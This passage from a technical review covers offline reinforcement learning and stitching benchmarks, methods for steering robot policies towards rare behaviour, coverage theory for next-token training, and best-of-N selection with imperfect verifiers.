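| Scene with drawer and window | 0% | 88% | 76% |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 buttons | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 buttons | 0% | 37% | 26% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 0% | 40% | 91% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0% | 0% | 27% |
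| Humanoid, medium maze | 0% | 34% | 69% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Four-legged robot with a football | 0% | 28% | 39% |

The last column is a demanding comparison because it shows the best result on each task, whichever method achieved it. ReBRAC had the best result in both mazes for the four-legged robot. A second cloned policy, with a simpler bell-curve output, scored 3% on the single cube and 1% on the scene, hardly better than the flow policy.

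The cloned policies fail partly because the recorded play had no particular goal. A policy that has learned to put a cube in random places will rarely put it in the required one. The steering network can choose the required place, which probably accounts for much of the rise from 3% to 93%. IDQL, which samples several actions at each step and keeps one with a high value, reached 96% on the same task. Moving one cube takes one pick-and-place movement, so this result is weak evidence about stitching. The scene is a better test because its tasks take at least two operations, and steering raised success there from 0% to 88%.

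Steering can stay at 0% even when the recordings contain what the task requires. OGBench also uses the same recordings to train policies that can aim for any goal. A version of IQL trained this way solved the 3 × 3 puzzle 95% of the time, averaged over five goals, so it must have solved each goal, including the one in the steering test, at least about 75% of the time. It probably did better because a policy trained for many goals can treat every arrangement in a recording as a success at reaching that arrangement, while a learner with one fixed goal sees far fewer successes.

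The steering method can also limit performance. DSRL trains one network to estimate the value of each action and a second to predict that estimate from the noise that produces the action. Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* that the second network loses detail. Their offline reimplementation of DSRL did poorly at moving two cubes. On a real robot, it failed all 20 attempts to plug in a bulb, which was worse than the cloned policies. Their own method directly calculates how a change in the noise would change the action's value, and it had the highest success rate on all four real-robot tasks. The two methods used different kinds of flow policy, but both learned from the same demonstrations, so a lack of data did not cause DSRL's failure on the bulb task.

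### Short recordings and long routes

OGBench tests stitching most directly with maze recordings at most four cells long each. A policy may need to join up to eight of them to reach its goal. The table compares two methods on these short recordings and on ordinary long ones. HIQL learns values that can pass from one recording to another, and uses them to choose a nearby subgoal before choosing an action. CRL estimates how well the policy that made the recordings would do, using only what happened later in each recording.

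| Maze | HIQL, long recordings | HIQL, short recordings | CRL, long recordings | CRL, short recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 96% | 94% | 95% | 53% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 91% | 67% | 83% | 11% |
| Four-legged robot, giant | 65% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 89% | 88% | 60% | 36% |
| Humanoid, large | 49% | 28% | 24% | 4% |
| Humanoid, giant | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

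HIQL stitches almost perfectly in the medium mazes, while CRL loses a large part of its success there. In the giant mazes, neither method does well with short recordings. Newer methods have narrowed this gap. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the relative drop in success when a method has to stitch. HIQL lost 36.9% on average and two other methods lost about 19%, but the paper's own method, LAVL, lost only 1.1%.

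More data alone did not solve the remaining problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard methods with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were four of the hardest in OGBench: an eight-cube rearrangement task, two large button puzzles and the giant humanoid maze. Every method failed completely with eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger helped somewhat on some tasks but mastered none. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using recordings from the same scripts, which suggests that poor coverage was not the main cause of the failures.

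They blame the length of the tasks. In TD learning, each estimate is calculated from the next one and inherits its error. To isolate the effect, they built a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. Although the recordings covered every position and action, the values were less accurate at positions further from the end. As the lock got longer, ordinary TD learning got worse faster than a version that passed values back 64 steps at a time.

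If each backward link makes the estimated distance to the goal 0.1 steps too short, one-step links produce an error of 300 steps over a 3,000-step route, while 64-step links produce an error of about 5. But each 64-step link keeps the whole recorded segment, including any detours, so the learner can't switch to another recording partway through.

The paper's own method, SHARSA, shortens the task by using subgoals and a value function with long links. A cloned policy proposes several subgoals, the value function picks the best, and a second cloned policy carries out the movements. This is best-of-N selection applied to subgoals. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered all four.

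Another approach joins routes in the middle. If V(s, g) is the value of getting from s to g, then for any place w in between,

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g),

because going through w is one way to reach g. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, use this rule to build values for long routes out of values for shorter ones. Each round can double the length, so a route of 3,000 steps needs as few as 12 rounds. But if the learner can pick any place as w, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. The method therefore considers only places that lie between s and g on the same recording.

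That restriction hinders stitching. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *GTRL* that a pair of places that no recording connects, such as A and C in the maze, never gets a training target. Its value depends entirely on how the network generalises from other pairs.

They also show that the rule can underestimate distances when an action's outcome is random. Suppose an action leads at random either to a place one step from the goal or to a corridor ten steps long. The rule can join the action to the shorter route and estimate a distance of 2 steps, when the true value corresponds to about 6.4. More data would not correct this. GTRL fixes both problems by adding one-step TD targets, which average over what can happen next and don't need a recording that connects the two places. It had the highest average success rate of the methods tested on 19 OGBench tasks.

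### Joining recordings that never quite meet

In the maze example, both recordings pass through exactly the same point B. Real recordings almost never do, because a robot's joints, speed and surroundings are never quite the same twice. Stitching then depends on whether the network treats similar situations as interchangeable, which is sometimes a mistake. For example, two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together, but no robot can step from one to the other. *ASTRO* (2025), which creates artificial stitched recordings for training, addresses this problem with a learned model of how the world responds to actions. A planner proposes actions to bridge the gap, and the model predicts where they would lead.

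Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, studied stitching in a small grid world where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets. The agents learned by practising rather than from fixed recordings, but the researchers controlled which tasks they practised. In one experiment, one of the three boxes was always on its target during training, and in the test the agent had to move all three. CRL and other methods that pass no values between attempts still did well, in some cases nearly as well as TD learning. Larger value networks improved both kinds of method, and made more difference than the choice between them. Larger networks had not brought similar gains on the eight-cube and giant-maze tasks, perhaps because errors can build up far more there than in a small grid.

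Another experiment tested whether agents could join two routes at a shared point. The agents practised moving boxes from one quarter of the board to a neighbouring quarter, and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which they could do by making two familiar moves in a row. With one box, a TD method called DQN succeeded nearly every time, but its success rate fell as the number of boxes grew and reached zero with four. With several boxes, the agent sometimes carried one towards the final quarter before it had moved the others to the neighbouring one. It often failed from the resulting arrangement, which it had never seen in training.

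## Pushing a robot policy towards behaviour it rarely or never shows

Selection and stitching both work only if the base policy sometimes generates the right action. If it does so once in 10,000 tries, a robot that picks from five or ten samples at each step will almost never have that action among them. Some methods therefore push the action in a chosen direction while the policy is still generating it. This can produce rare behaviour in far fewer tries. It can also produce actions that the policy would never generate by itself, though many of these fail.

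### Bending an action as it forms

Diffusion policies, like flow policies, turn random noise into an action in small steps, and at each step the network estimates how much noise remains. Classifier guidance, which Attarian and colleagues used with their verifier, pushes each step towards a better predicted outcome.

Suppose an action is a single number that the policy draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and larger numbers are better. Choosing the best of 5 samples gives about 1.2 on average, and raising that average to 3 takes between 400 and 500 samples. Ideal guidance of strength s multiplies each action's probability by exp(s × score) and rescales. If the score is the number itself, this shifts the whole bell curve up by s, so with s = 3 one guided sample is enough to get 3 on average.

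This is the same formula as the exact solution to RL with a drift penalty, with s in place of 1/β. Ideal guidance would therefore stay within the base policy's support, and its advantage over sampling would be that it needs less computation. Real guidance only approximates the formula. Strong guidance can produce partly denoised actions unlike any in the network's training data, and the network's noise estimates for them may be wrong.

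Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, get the push from a dynamics model, a separate network that predicts how the scene will look after the robot acts. The user supplies images of wanted outcomes, such as a switch in the "on" position, and can add images of unwanted ones. A pretrained vision network turns the images into lists of numbers, and the method measures how far the predicted scene is from each. The action's score is

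log Σ exp(−distance to wanted image / σ) − log Σ exp(−distance to unwanted image / σ),

where each sum runs over the images of that kind and σ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. The nearest images dominate each sum, so the robot can aim for whichever wanted outcome is easiest to reach from where it is. Du and Song repeat each noise-removal step four times, which gives the policy a chance to repair the action after each push. This allows stronger guidance before the movements become incoherent.

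In tests on a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button and a switch, guidance produced the wanted behaviour 70% of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as the base policy did.

### A behaviour with 1% of its training data

Du and Song tested guidance on rare behaviour by removing most recordings of turning on the switch from the base policy's training data. Even when they kept only 1% of these recordings, the guided policy turned on the switch in 40% of trials. Using the same dynamics model to pick the best of five sampled actions did consistently worse than guidance when the recordings were scarce.

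The comparison used only five samples, so it doesn't show how well sampling could do with more. If 1% of the policy's proposals at some moment head for the switch, five samples include at least one of them about 5% of the time, and 50 samples about 39%. The dynamics model also had an advantage over the base policy, because Du and Song removed the switch recordings only from the base policy's data. They trained the dynamics model on the benchmark's full dataset, so it could still learn what turning on the switch looks like.

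Sampling can also fail when the aim is to avoid a behaviour, because once the robot is close to an object, every action the policy proposes may lead to that behaviour. With guidance, the robot almost always avoided unwanted behaviours and still did something else useful. With sampling, it more often performed the unwanted behaviour or did nothing.

In the 1% experiment, the base policy's training data still included a few examples of the target behaviour. Du and Song also tried to get a real robot to do something that its policy's training data didn't include at all. The policy was trained on about 2,000 recordings of people placing cups on saucers, and the goal was to reach for a computer mouse. The dynamics model was trained on another 3,648 recordings of people moving computer mice. Guidance doubled the number of times the robot went for the mouse, though it still went for the cup more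 often. Guidance changed where the hand went but didn't give the policy a working grasp. Du and Song had expected this policy to fail to pick up the mouse, so they counted an attempted grasp as a success.

### A correction learned from new demonstrations

*Proxy Policy Steering* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pushes the base policy towards new behaviour using 50 new demonstrations per task. It trains two small networks, called proxies, each about 1% of the size of the base policy. The reference proxy learns to imitate what the base policy would do in the scenes from the demonstrations. The task proxy starts as a copy of the reference proxy and then trains on the operator's actions. The difference between the two proxies estimates how the demonstrations would change the base policy.

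The base policy is a flow policy. At each of its ten steps from noise to action, the method replaces the direction it predicts with

base policy's direction + 0.4 × (task proxy's direction − reference proxy's direction).

Small networks imitate a large one imperfectly, but the task proxy starts as a copy of the reference proxy, so the two make similar errors, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the error. When Ning and colleagues subtracted the base policy's direction instead of the reference proxy's, average success in simulation fell from 64% to 55%. Where the demonstrations change nothing, the proxies' outputs match, so the correction is zero and the base policy acts as usual.

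In terms of probabilities, the correction approximates

base probability × (task proxy's probability / reference proxy's probability)^0.4,

rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the base policy and the reference proxy both open a drawer before trying to put something in it 10% of the time, and the task proxy does so 80% of the time. The formula raises the combined policy's rate from 10% to 32%. If the base probability were zero, the result would be zero too. But Ning and colleagues note that correcting every step does not produce exactly this distribution. Adding to the direction can also move an action somewhere the base policy would not have taken it.

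An early correction can change which strategy the policy settles on, leaving the base policy to fill in the details of the movement. Ning and colleagues also trained a network to correct the finished action, as SCORE does alongside its noise steering. This approach did worse than a small policy trained from scratch on the same 50 demonstrations, probably because the base policy had already committed to the wrong movement.

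With π0 as the base policy, average success on eight real tasks rose from 5% to 55% (from 4 to 44 successes in 80 attempts). π0 had failed every attempt at six of them: pushing down a toaster lever, taking shoes out of a box, loading a coffee maker, folding jeans, putting a flower in a vase, and putting toy cars in a drawer. The corrected policy succeeded at least once on all six. With the newer π0.5, the average gain was 55 percentage points over 12 real and simulated tasks.

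The advantage over DSRL, the noise-steering method, depended on whether the base policy ever succeeded. On a Libero task where π0 already succeeded 17% of the time, both methods reached 100%. On the four real tasks where π0.5 always failed, DSRL did not improve performance. However, Ning and colleagues used the version of DSRL that learns only from recorded data, and stopped training after 1,000 steps because it became unstable. Practice on the robot might have helped, though DSRL would still have needed an occasional success to learn from.

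### Where the new behaviour came from

If π0 could already fold jeans on rare occasions, the proxies only made an existing behaviour more frequent. Ten failures cannot rule this out, since they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Even 60 failures across the six tasks are compatible with an average rate of about 5%. A more direct test would be to draw thousands of actions from π0 in each scene and look for any that resemble the demonstrated ones.

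Other evidence suggests that the task-specific behaviour came mainly from the 50 demonstrations. The small policy trained from scratch learned the same tasks without access to the base policy. It was less successful with 50 demonstrations, but it nearly caught up on the two hardest simulated tasks when both methods had 200.

A test with a ringing phone gives clearer evidence. The robot had to find the ringing phone among others that looked identical. The proxies received the sound, while the base policy received only images, so it could not tell the phones apart. The choice of phone must therefore have come from the proxies. Ning and colleagues' method did better on this task than every alternative they tried, including a small policy that also received the sound.

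Compared with π0.5 alone, the corrected policy had 93% fewer failures from choosing the wrong strategy, such as trying to put a toy in a closed drawer. It also had 87% fewer failures from drifting into unfamiliar situations than the policy trained from scratch. So the demonstrations mostly supplied the strategy, and the base policy made the robot better at coping when something went wrong.

The combination could do things that neither the demonstrations nor π0.5 had shown. In one attempt, a person unfolded the jeans partway through, and the robot repaired the fold and finished the task. The demonstrations contained no recoveries, and π0.5 had never managed to fold the jeans by itself. Fine-tuning the base policy on the same demonstrations preserved less of the ability to recover. When people or the simulator disturbed the task partway through, success fell by 15.8 points after fine-tuning,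 compared with 7.8 with the proxies.

Proxy steering therefore overcomes the limits of the base policy's data mainly by adding data. It resembles training on human corrections, except that the new knowledge goes into separate networks and the base policy's weights stay the same. Ning and colleagues caution that the method relies on a strong base policy, and that training a new policy from scratch may be better when the base policy is weak.

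### When the base policy lacks the skill

Guidance without new demonstrations works less well far from the training data. *VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) guides a policy with a recording of one of its own successes. A vision-language model selects the distances that matter at each stage of the task, such as the distance from the gripper to a cable. In a new scene, guidance pushes the policy's actions so that these distances change as they did in the recording.

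They tested this on a real robot arm with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag. They placed the cable at different distances from its usual training positions, measured in standard deviations of the demonstrators' grasp positions.

| Distance from the training positions | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
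| 2 to 4.5 | 8 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| More than 4.5 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

At intermediate distances, a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time if guidance made no difference. At the largest distances, guidance made no measurable difference, although 12 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. In the guided attempts that failed, the gripper still reached the cable, and most failures came during the grasp. As with the computer mouse, guidance brought the hand to the right place, but the policy couldn't complete the task from there.

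Guidance also improved the robot's choice of object more than its handling. Bucker and colleagues put a cable, a banana and a spoon on the table and named one of them. With guidance, the robot went for the named object in 23 of 24 attempts, up from 13 without it, but got the object into the bag in only 15, up from 8.

They conclude that guidance helps more when the base policy is more competent, citing simulations in which π0.5 improved from 26.3% to 37.5% and a weaker policy, GR00T N1.7, improved only from 9.9% to 11.8%. The results for each type of change fit this conclusion less well. GR00T gained 3 points when objects moved, from a baseline of 0.5%, but only 0.7 points when the task changed, from a baseline of 19.3%. The cable experiment is stronger evidence, because it changes the distance from the training data while keeping the same policy. Guidance also helped little where π0.5 already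 did well, and sometimes made it worse.

Practice with rewards doesn't remove the need for existing skills either. *Beyond Action Residuals* (Yu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZPRL, which uses RL to train a small network that adjusts a few numbers inside a frozen policy, usually between 8 and 32. These numbers summarise what the robot sees, and the policy uses them to generate its actions. On four real tasks, ZPRL raised average success by 33.7 percentage points. On the hardest task, inserting banknotes into a wallet, success rose from 20% to 77.5%.

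ZPRL multiplies each adjustment by a fixed scale, which works best at an intermediate value. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut on a peg, final success was 86% at a scale of 0.10, 98% at 0.20 and 74% at 0.50. Small adjustments limit how much the robot's behaviour can change, while large ones give the frozen parts of the policy inputs unlike those they learned to use. Du and Song, and Ning and colleagues, also found that pushing a policy harder helps only up to a point.

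Yu, Lei and colleagues say that ZPRL is not designed to create behaviours the base policy lacks. For example, if banknotes are bent and the policy has never learned to flatten them, someone first has to record demonstrations of flattening and update the policy. ZPRL can then learn when to use the new skill.

A policy can also perform a skill in some situations but not in the one where the robot needs it. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose policies that each succeeded more than 90% of the time on individual tasks in one simulated scene. When the instruction changed partway through a task, the policies completed the new task only 25%, 30% and 40% of the time. They tended to continue the old task because each training recording covers one task and rarely shows how to switch to another.

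Chen, Tian and colleagues fix this by generating the missing transitions between tasks. A motion planner connects a point in the middle of one task to a suitable point in another, and the policy trains on these transitions, then on its own successful attempts. In a real kitchen, the improved policy switched tasks successfully 2.2 times as often as one fine-tuned only on human demonstrations.

### How often steering chooses unlikely actions

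None of these robot experiments measures how often the steered policy leaves the base policy's support, but Hossain and colleagues ran a test of this kind on simpler methods. They counted how often each method chose an action to which the frozen policy gave a probability below some threshold:

| How the method chooses actions | Below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 11.8% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
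| Frozen policy × a network trained on goals | 8.9% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Frozen policy × probabilities based on estimated value | 34.8% | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| Highest estimated value, ignoring the policy | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The frozen policy's rates are above zero because it sometimes samples an unlikely action. Multiplication can't raise a probability of zero, but it can make very unlikely actions much more common. With probabilities based on value, the combined policy chose actions below the 0.1% threshold about 25 times as often as the frozen policy. Choosing by value alone almost always selected actions that the frozen policy would hardly ever take.

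Unlikely actions are useful only if the network that rates them highly estimates their value accurately. In separate tests on simulated walking and hopping robots, Hossain and colleagues moved each of the frozen policy's actions in the direction that most increased its estimated value. The adjusted actions scored higher than the frozen policy in 3 of 12 combinations of robot and goal, but more than 100 points lower in 7 others, and several attempts with the hopping robot ended early. The value estimates were reliable for actions like the recorded ones, but the adjustments led the robot towards actions for which the estimates were unreliable.

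## What next-token training keeps for later selection

The robot policies in the previous sections learned from small datasets, and selection often failed because the base policy never or almost never took the needed action. A language model learns from far more text, so a good response to a prompt is more likely to resemble something in its data. Selection then depends on how much probability the trained model gives that response. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues show that the usual measure of progress in next-token training can be a poor guide to this probability.

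### Two ways to score a model

Next-token training adjusts a model to give more probability to each next token in the recorded text. The usual measure of progress is cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability of the recorded token). This value is 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one with probability 0.01, and the values add up over a whole response.

Some cross-entropy is unavoidable because the text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the KL divergence, the average of log(probability in the data / probability under the model) over responses drawn from the data.

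For a given dataset, cross-entropy and this KL divergence differ by a constant, so training that lowers one lowers the other equally. But an average can hide a few responses that the model badly neglects. Chen and colleagues therefore define the coverage profile:

coverage profile at N = chance that a response drawn from the data is at least N times rarer under the model than in the data.

Lower is better. The KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio, while the profile measures how often the ratio is extreme.

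Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, and compare two models:

| Response | Data | Model 1 | Data ÷ model 1 | Model 2 | Data ÷ model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 79% | 0.76 | 25% | 2.4 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 35% | 0.86 |
| C | 10% | 1% | 10 | 40% | 0.25 |

At N = 5, model 1 has a profile of 10%, because C is the only response it makes at least five times too rare, and model 2 has a profile of zero. At N = 2, the profile is still 10% for model 1 but rises to 60% for model 2. The KL divergence is 0.19 for model 1 and 0.34 for model 2, so model 1 has the lower cross-entropy.

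Now suppose only one of the three responses is right for a task, and a verifier can recognise it. Ten samples from model 2 include the right response at least 94% of the time, whichever it is, while ten samples from model 1 include C only about 10% of the time. Model 1 is better for a single answer when A is right, but model 2 is safer for selecting among several samples.

### Why best-of-N needs good coverage

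Take any reference policy that does well at a task, and measure the model's coverage profile against that policy instead of the data. Chen and colleagues prove that if the profile at M is no more than one half, and best-of-N with an exact verifier draws at least

N = 2M log(1/ε)

samples, its average reward falls short of the reference policy's by at most the profile at M plus ε. For example, if the profile at 100 is 5% and ε is 1%, about 920 samples are enough to come within 6 percentage points of the reference. The model produces each well-covered response at least a hundredth as often as the reference policy does, so a few hundred samples will very probably include one that is as good.

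Good coverage is also necessary for best-of-N to succeed on every task. If a task rewards exactly the responses that the model makes at least 2N times less likely than the reference policy does, the reference policy succeeds with probability equal to the profile at 2N. A single sample from the model succeeds at most 1/(2N) times as often, so N samples together succeed at most half as often. Best-of-N's success probability is therefore lower than the reference policy's by at least half the profile at 2N.

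Real tasks often require less coverage. If only the final answer to a mathematics problem counts, the model can succeed even if it gives little probability to most of the ways of reaching that answer. For this case, Chen and colleagues define a second version of the profile that compares the probabilities of answers instead of whole responses, and this version is never worse than the first.

The training data must also cover the task. Suppose 10% of the responses in the data are correct, and the model's profile at 100, measured against the data, is 0.5%. Measured against a policy that gives only the correct responses, its profile at 1,000 is at most 5%. Both the number of samples and the possible loss grow by a factor of 10, because correct responses make up a tenth of the data. If they made up one response in 10,000, both would grow by a factor of 10,000, and the guarantee would usually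 be useless. If the data contained no correct responses, there would be no guarantee, although the model might still produce one by combining other things it learned.

### The sampling cost that cross-entropy predicts

A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. Let c be the profile at N. The neglected responses contribute at least c log N to the KL divergence, and the other responses can offset at most c of that. The divergence is therefore at least c(log N − 1), which rearranges to

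coverage profile at N ≤ KL divergence / log(N/e).

With a KL divergence of 0.5, the bound guarantees a profile of at most 10% once N reaches about 400, and at most 5% once N reaches about 60,000. In general, the number of samples needed to reduce the loss to ε grows like exp(KL/ε).

This prediction becomes absurd for long responses because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens contributes 0.01, the total is 10, and the bound requires about 10^44 samples to guarantee a loss of at most 10%. Chen and colleagues prove that, in one simple family of models, any method that picks a model from the family can end up with a KL divergence proportional to the length of the response.

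Yet best-of-N often works well on long responses. The bound is exact or nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, so the explanation must be a property of the particular models that next-token training produces.

### Why coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy

The two measures can give very different results, as the earlier example of a rare yes-or-no event shows. If the event happens once in 1,000 cases, a training set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, the best-fitting model's KL divergence is infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.1% at every N because the event is so rare. That low figure is not reassuring if the missed event is the only one that earns a reward, as in the earlier three-button example.

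The paper's main theorem extends this to much richer models. With n training examples, the best-fitting model's profile at N is, with high probability, at most about

(fine complexity / n) / log N + coarse complexity / n.

Complexity here is the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models in the family. The fine version counts two models as different even if their log-probabilities differ only slightly, while the coarse version requires some log-probability to differ by a sizeable fraction of log N. Both terms shrink as the data grow, and the first also shrinks as N rises. The standard bound on the KL divergence has an extra factor that can be as large as the response length.

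The proof relies on the fact that next-token training scores a model by the total log-probability it assigns to the training examples. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and a candidate model has a profile of 2% at N = 1,000. About 200 of the examples are then at least 1,000 times less likely under the candidate than under the true distribution. Each of these lowers the candidate's total score, relative to the true distribution's, by at least log(1,000), or 6.9, so together they leave it about 1,400 behind. The candidate can be the best fit only if it makes up this deficit by chance on the other examples, which is very unlikely unless the family contains an enormous number of candidates.

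The argument holds however far the ratios exceed 1,000, because giving a response even less probability only lowers the candidate's score further. The KL divergence counts that further drop in full, so it can grow with length when the profile does not.

Length can still matter indirectly. For models with very many parameters, Chen and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how much each token in the data varies, given the text before it. A long response made mostly of predictable tokens adds little to this bound. But if longer responses contain more uncertain tokens, good coverage can require more examples.

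### What happens when the model cannot fit the data

The theorem's most important assumption is realizability, which means that the model family includes a model that matches the data distribution exactly. Without it, next-token training can yield a model with worse coverage than another in the family, however much data there is.

Suppose that every prompt has two equally common responses, and that the model family contains only two models. The first gives the responses probabilities of 40% and 60% on 99.5% of prompts and is exact on the rest. The second is exact on that 99.5%, but on the rest it gives one of the responses a probability of only 0.1%. The KL divergence is 0.020 for the first model and 0.014 for the second, because the first model's small error on many prompts outweighs the second's huge error on a few. With enough data, training will therefore produce the second model, even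 though it makes some responses 500 times too rare and the first makes none more than 1.25 times too rare.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the later task has the same mix of prompts as the training data, and that training finds the best-fitting model exactly. They prove better results for some families of models even without realizability, but it is an open question how far the theory applies to real language models.

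Their main experiment shows that cross-entropy and coverage do not always improve together. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 to find paths through networks with eight layers between the start and the target. Each network had four valid paths, and the training data always used the same one for a given network. One rule determined that path in 90% of networks, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%. The rule could be determined from the prompt, but only through a calculation too difficult for the models to learn at this stage.

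As training continued, the KL divergence kept falling, while coverage improved at first and then got worse. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that the model cannot tell the two kinds of network apart and considers only the two paths that the rules would choose:

| How the model divides its probability | KL divergence | Success with 1 sample | Success with 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on each path | 0.69 | 50% | 99.9% |
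| 90% on the more common rule's path | 0.33 | 82% | 96.5% |

The second division is better by cross-entropy and for a single attempt, but 10 samples miss the rarer path about a third of the time. In the experiment, KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but the profile predicted it better for large N. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model could not fit the data closely.

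Another experiment used networks with 8, 16 or 24 layers. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. The design made this result likely, because in 5% of the networks, half the layers offered a choice that followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. Guessing at more layers increases the KL divergence, but these networks can never add more than 5 percentage points to the coverage profile. If the model had made similar guesses in every network, coverage would have been poor throughout. The experiment therefore shows that KL divergence can grow while coverage stays about the same, but not how often this happens in ordinary text.

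### Choosing and training models for coverage

An engineer usually saves several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keeps the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out text. Choosing by coverage is harder because nobody knows the true probabilities in the data. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament among the checkpoints. The method calculates how often each rival gives a held-out response at least N times more probability than a checkpoint does, and uses the highest of these rates as that checkpoint's score. It then chooses the checkpoint with the lowest score.

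Suppose we compare two checkpoints on 1,000 held-out responses. The earlier checkpoint gives 60 of them at least 100 times the probability that the later one does, and the reverse is true for 5. The tournament picks the earlier checkpoint, even if the later one has lower cross-entropy. In the experiment with two rules, the checkpoints chosen by the tournament had better pass@N than those chosen by KL divergence. The tournament doesn't need realizability, but it can't detect a response whose probability is equally low under every checkpoint.

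The paper's other proposals change how the model trains or generates text. Ordinary gradient descent, with one pass through the data, can produce coverage that worsens with length, because some prompts cause much larger updates than others. Scaling each update according to its size removes this dependence on length. Another method makes a small update after each generated token and undoes these updates once the response is complete. A third method, for training a model to imitate a larger one, ignores the rest of a response once the two models' predictions diverge too far. The proofs for these three methods cover only a simplified model with fixed features.

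In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on a full-sized language model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. Their method records how well the model predicts each example before fine-tuning. During training, it skips the examples whose predictions have improved most since then, so more of the training goes to those the model still predicts poorly. They fine-tuned the model on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and test, by up to 16.8 percentage points. Pass@1 rose in some combinations and fell in others.

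The wider coverage also helped later RL. After the same RL training, models first trained with the new method scored 1.2 to 3.9 points higher on pass@1 in all five comparisons. On one programming test, the new method was behind ordinary fine-tuning before RL (51.4% against 53.0%) but ahead after it (73.5% against 69.6%). But good coverage at the start may not last. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that best-of-N always samples from the same base model, whereas RL samples from a policy whose coverage changes during training.

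### When the verifier makes mistakes

The guarantees so far assume an exact verifier. With a learned one, drawing more samples also gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake.

Suppose that a model answers correctly 10% of the time. The verifier scores right answers 0.99 and nearly all wrong answers 0, but one answer in 10,000 is a wrong one that it scores 1. Best-of-N returns this flawed answer whenever it appears:

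| Samples | Chance that a flawed answer appears | Chance that best-of-N is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.01% |

Huang and colleagues measure a verifier's quality by ε², its average squared error on the base policy's outputs. In this example, ε is about 0.01, so the verifier looks excellent. But best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by up to N, so the average squared error on the selected output can be as high as Nε², and the average error as high as √N × ε.

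For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-N falls short of a target policy by at most about

C log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε.

C measures how well the base policy covers the target. It is the average, over the target's outputs, of the target's probability divided by the base policy's. If the base policy is right 10% of the time, and the target gives only those correct answers in the same relative proportions, then C = 10. With ε = 0.01 and constant factors ignored, the bound is 0.56 at N = 100, falls to 0.31 at around N = 440, and rises to 1.0 at N = 10,000. The bound is loose for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, because there the first term can fall exponentially with N. This is why 50 samples were enough in the example. But Huang and colleagues prove that the growth with √N is unavoidable in the worst case.

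Their correction is a form of pessimism, like the methods for offline RL in the section on recorded play. It gives each output the probability

base probability × max{0, (score − λ) / β},

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The method estimates λ from a batch of samples, then accepts or rejects samples at random so that outputs appear in these proportions. An output gains probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds λ, so a slightly higher score cannot make a rare output dominate.

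In the example, β = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 0.49. The method then multiplies the probability of right answers by 9.99 and that of the flawed answer by 10.2. It is right 99.9% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't change this. In general, a suitable β guarantees a shortfall of at most about √C × ε, which is 0.03 in the earlier calculation with C = 10. No method can guarantee a much smaller shortfall.

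Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 samples per question on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder mathematics (MATH). The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer from the base model. OASST is the smallest of the four verifiers they tested, and ARMO-RM is the largest.

| Base model and test | Verifier | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
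| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −6% | +1% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | −12% | +4% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | −20% | +10% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | LLAMA-RM | +133% | +130% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +64% | +53% |

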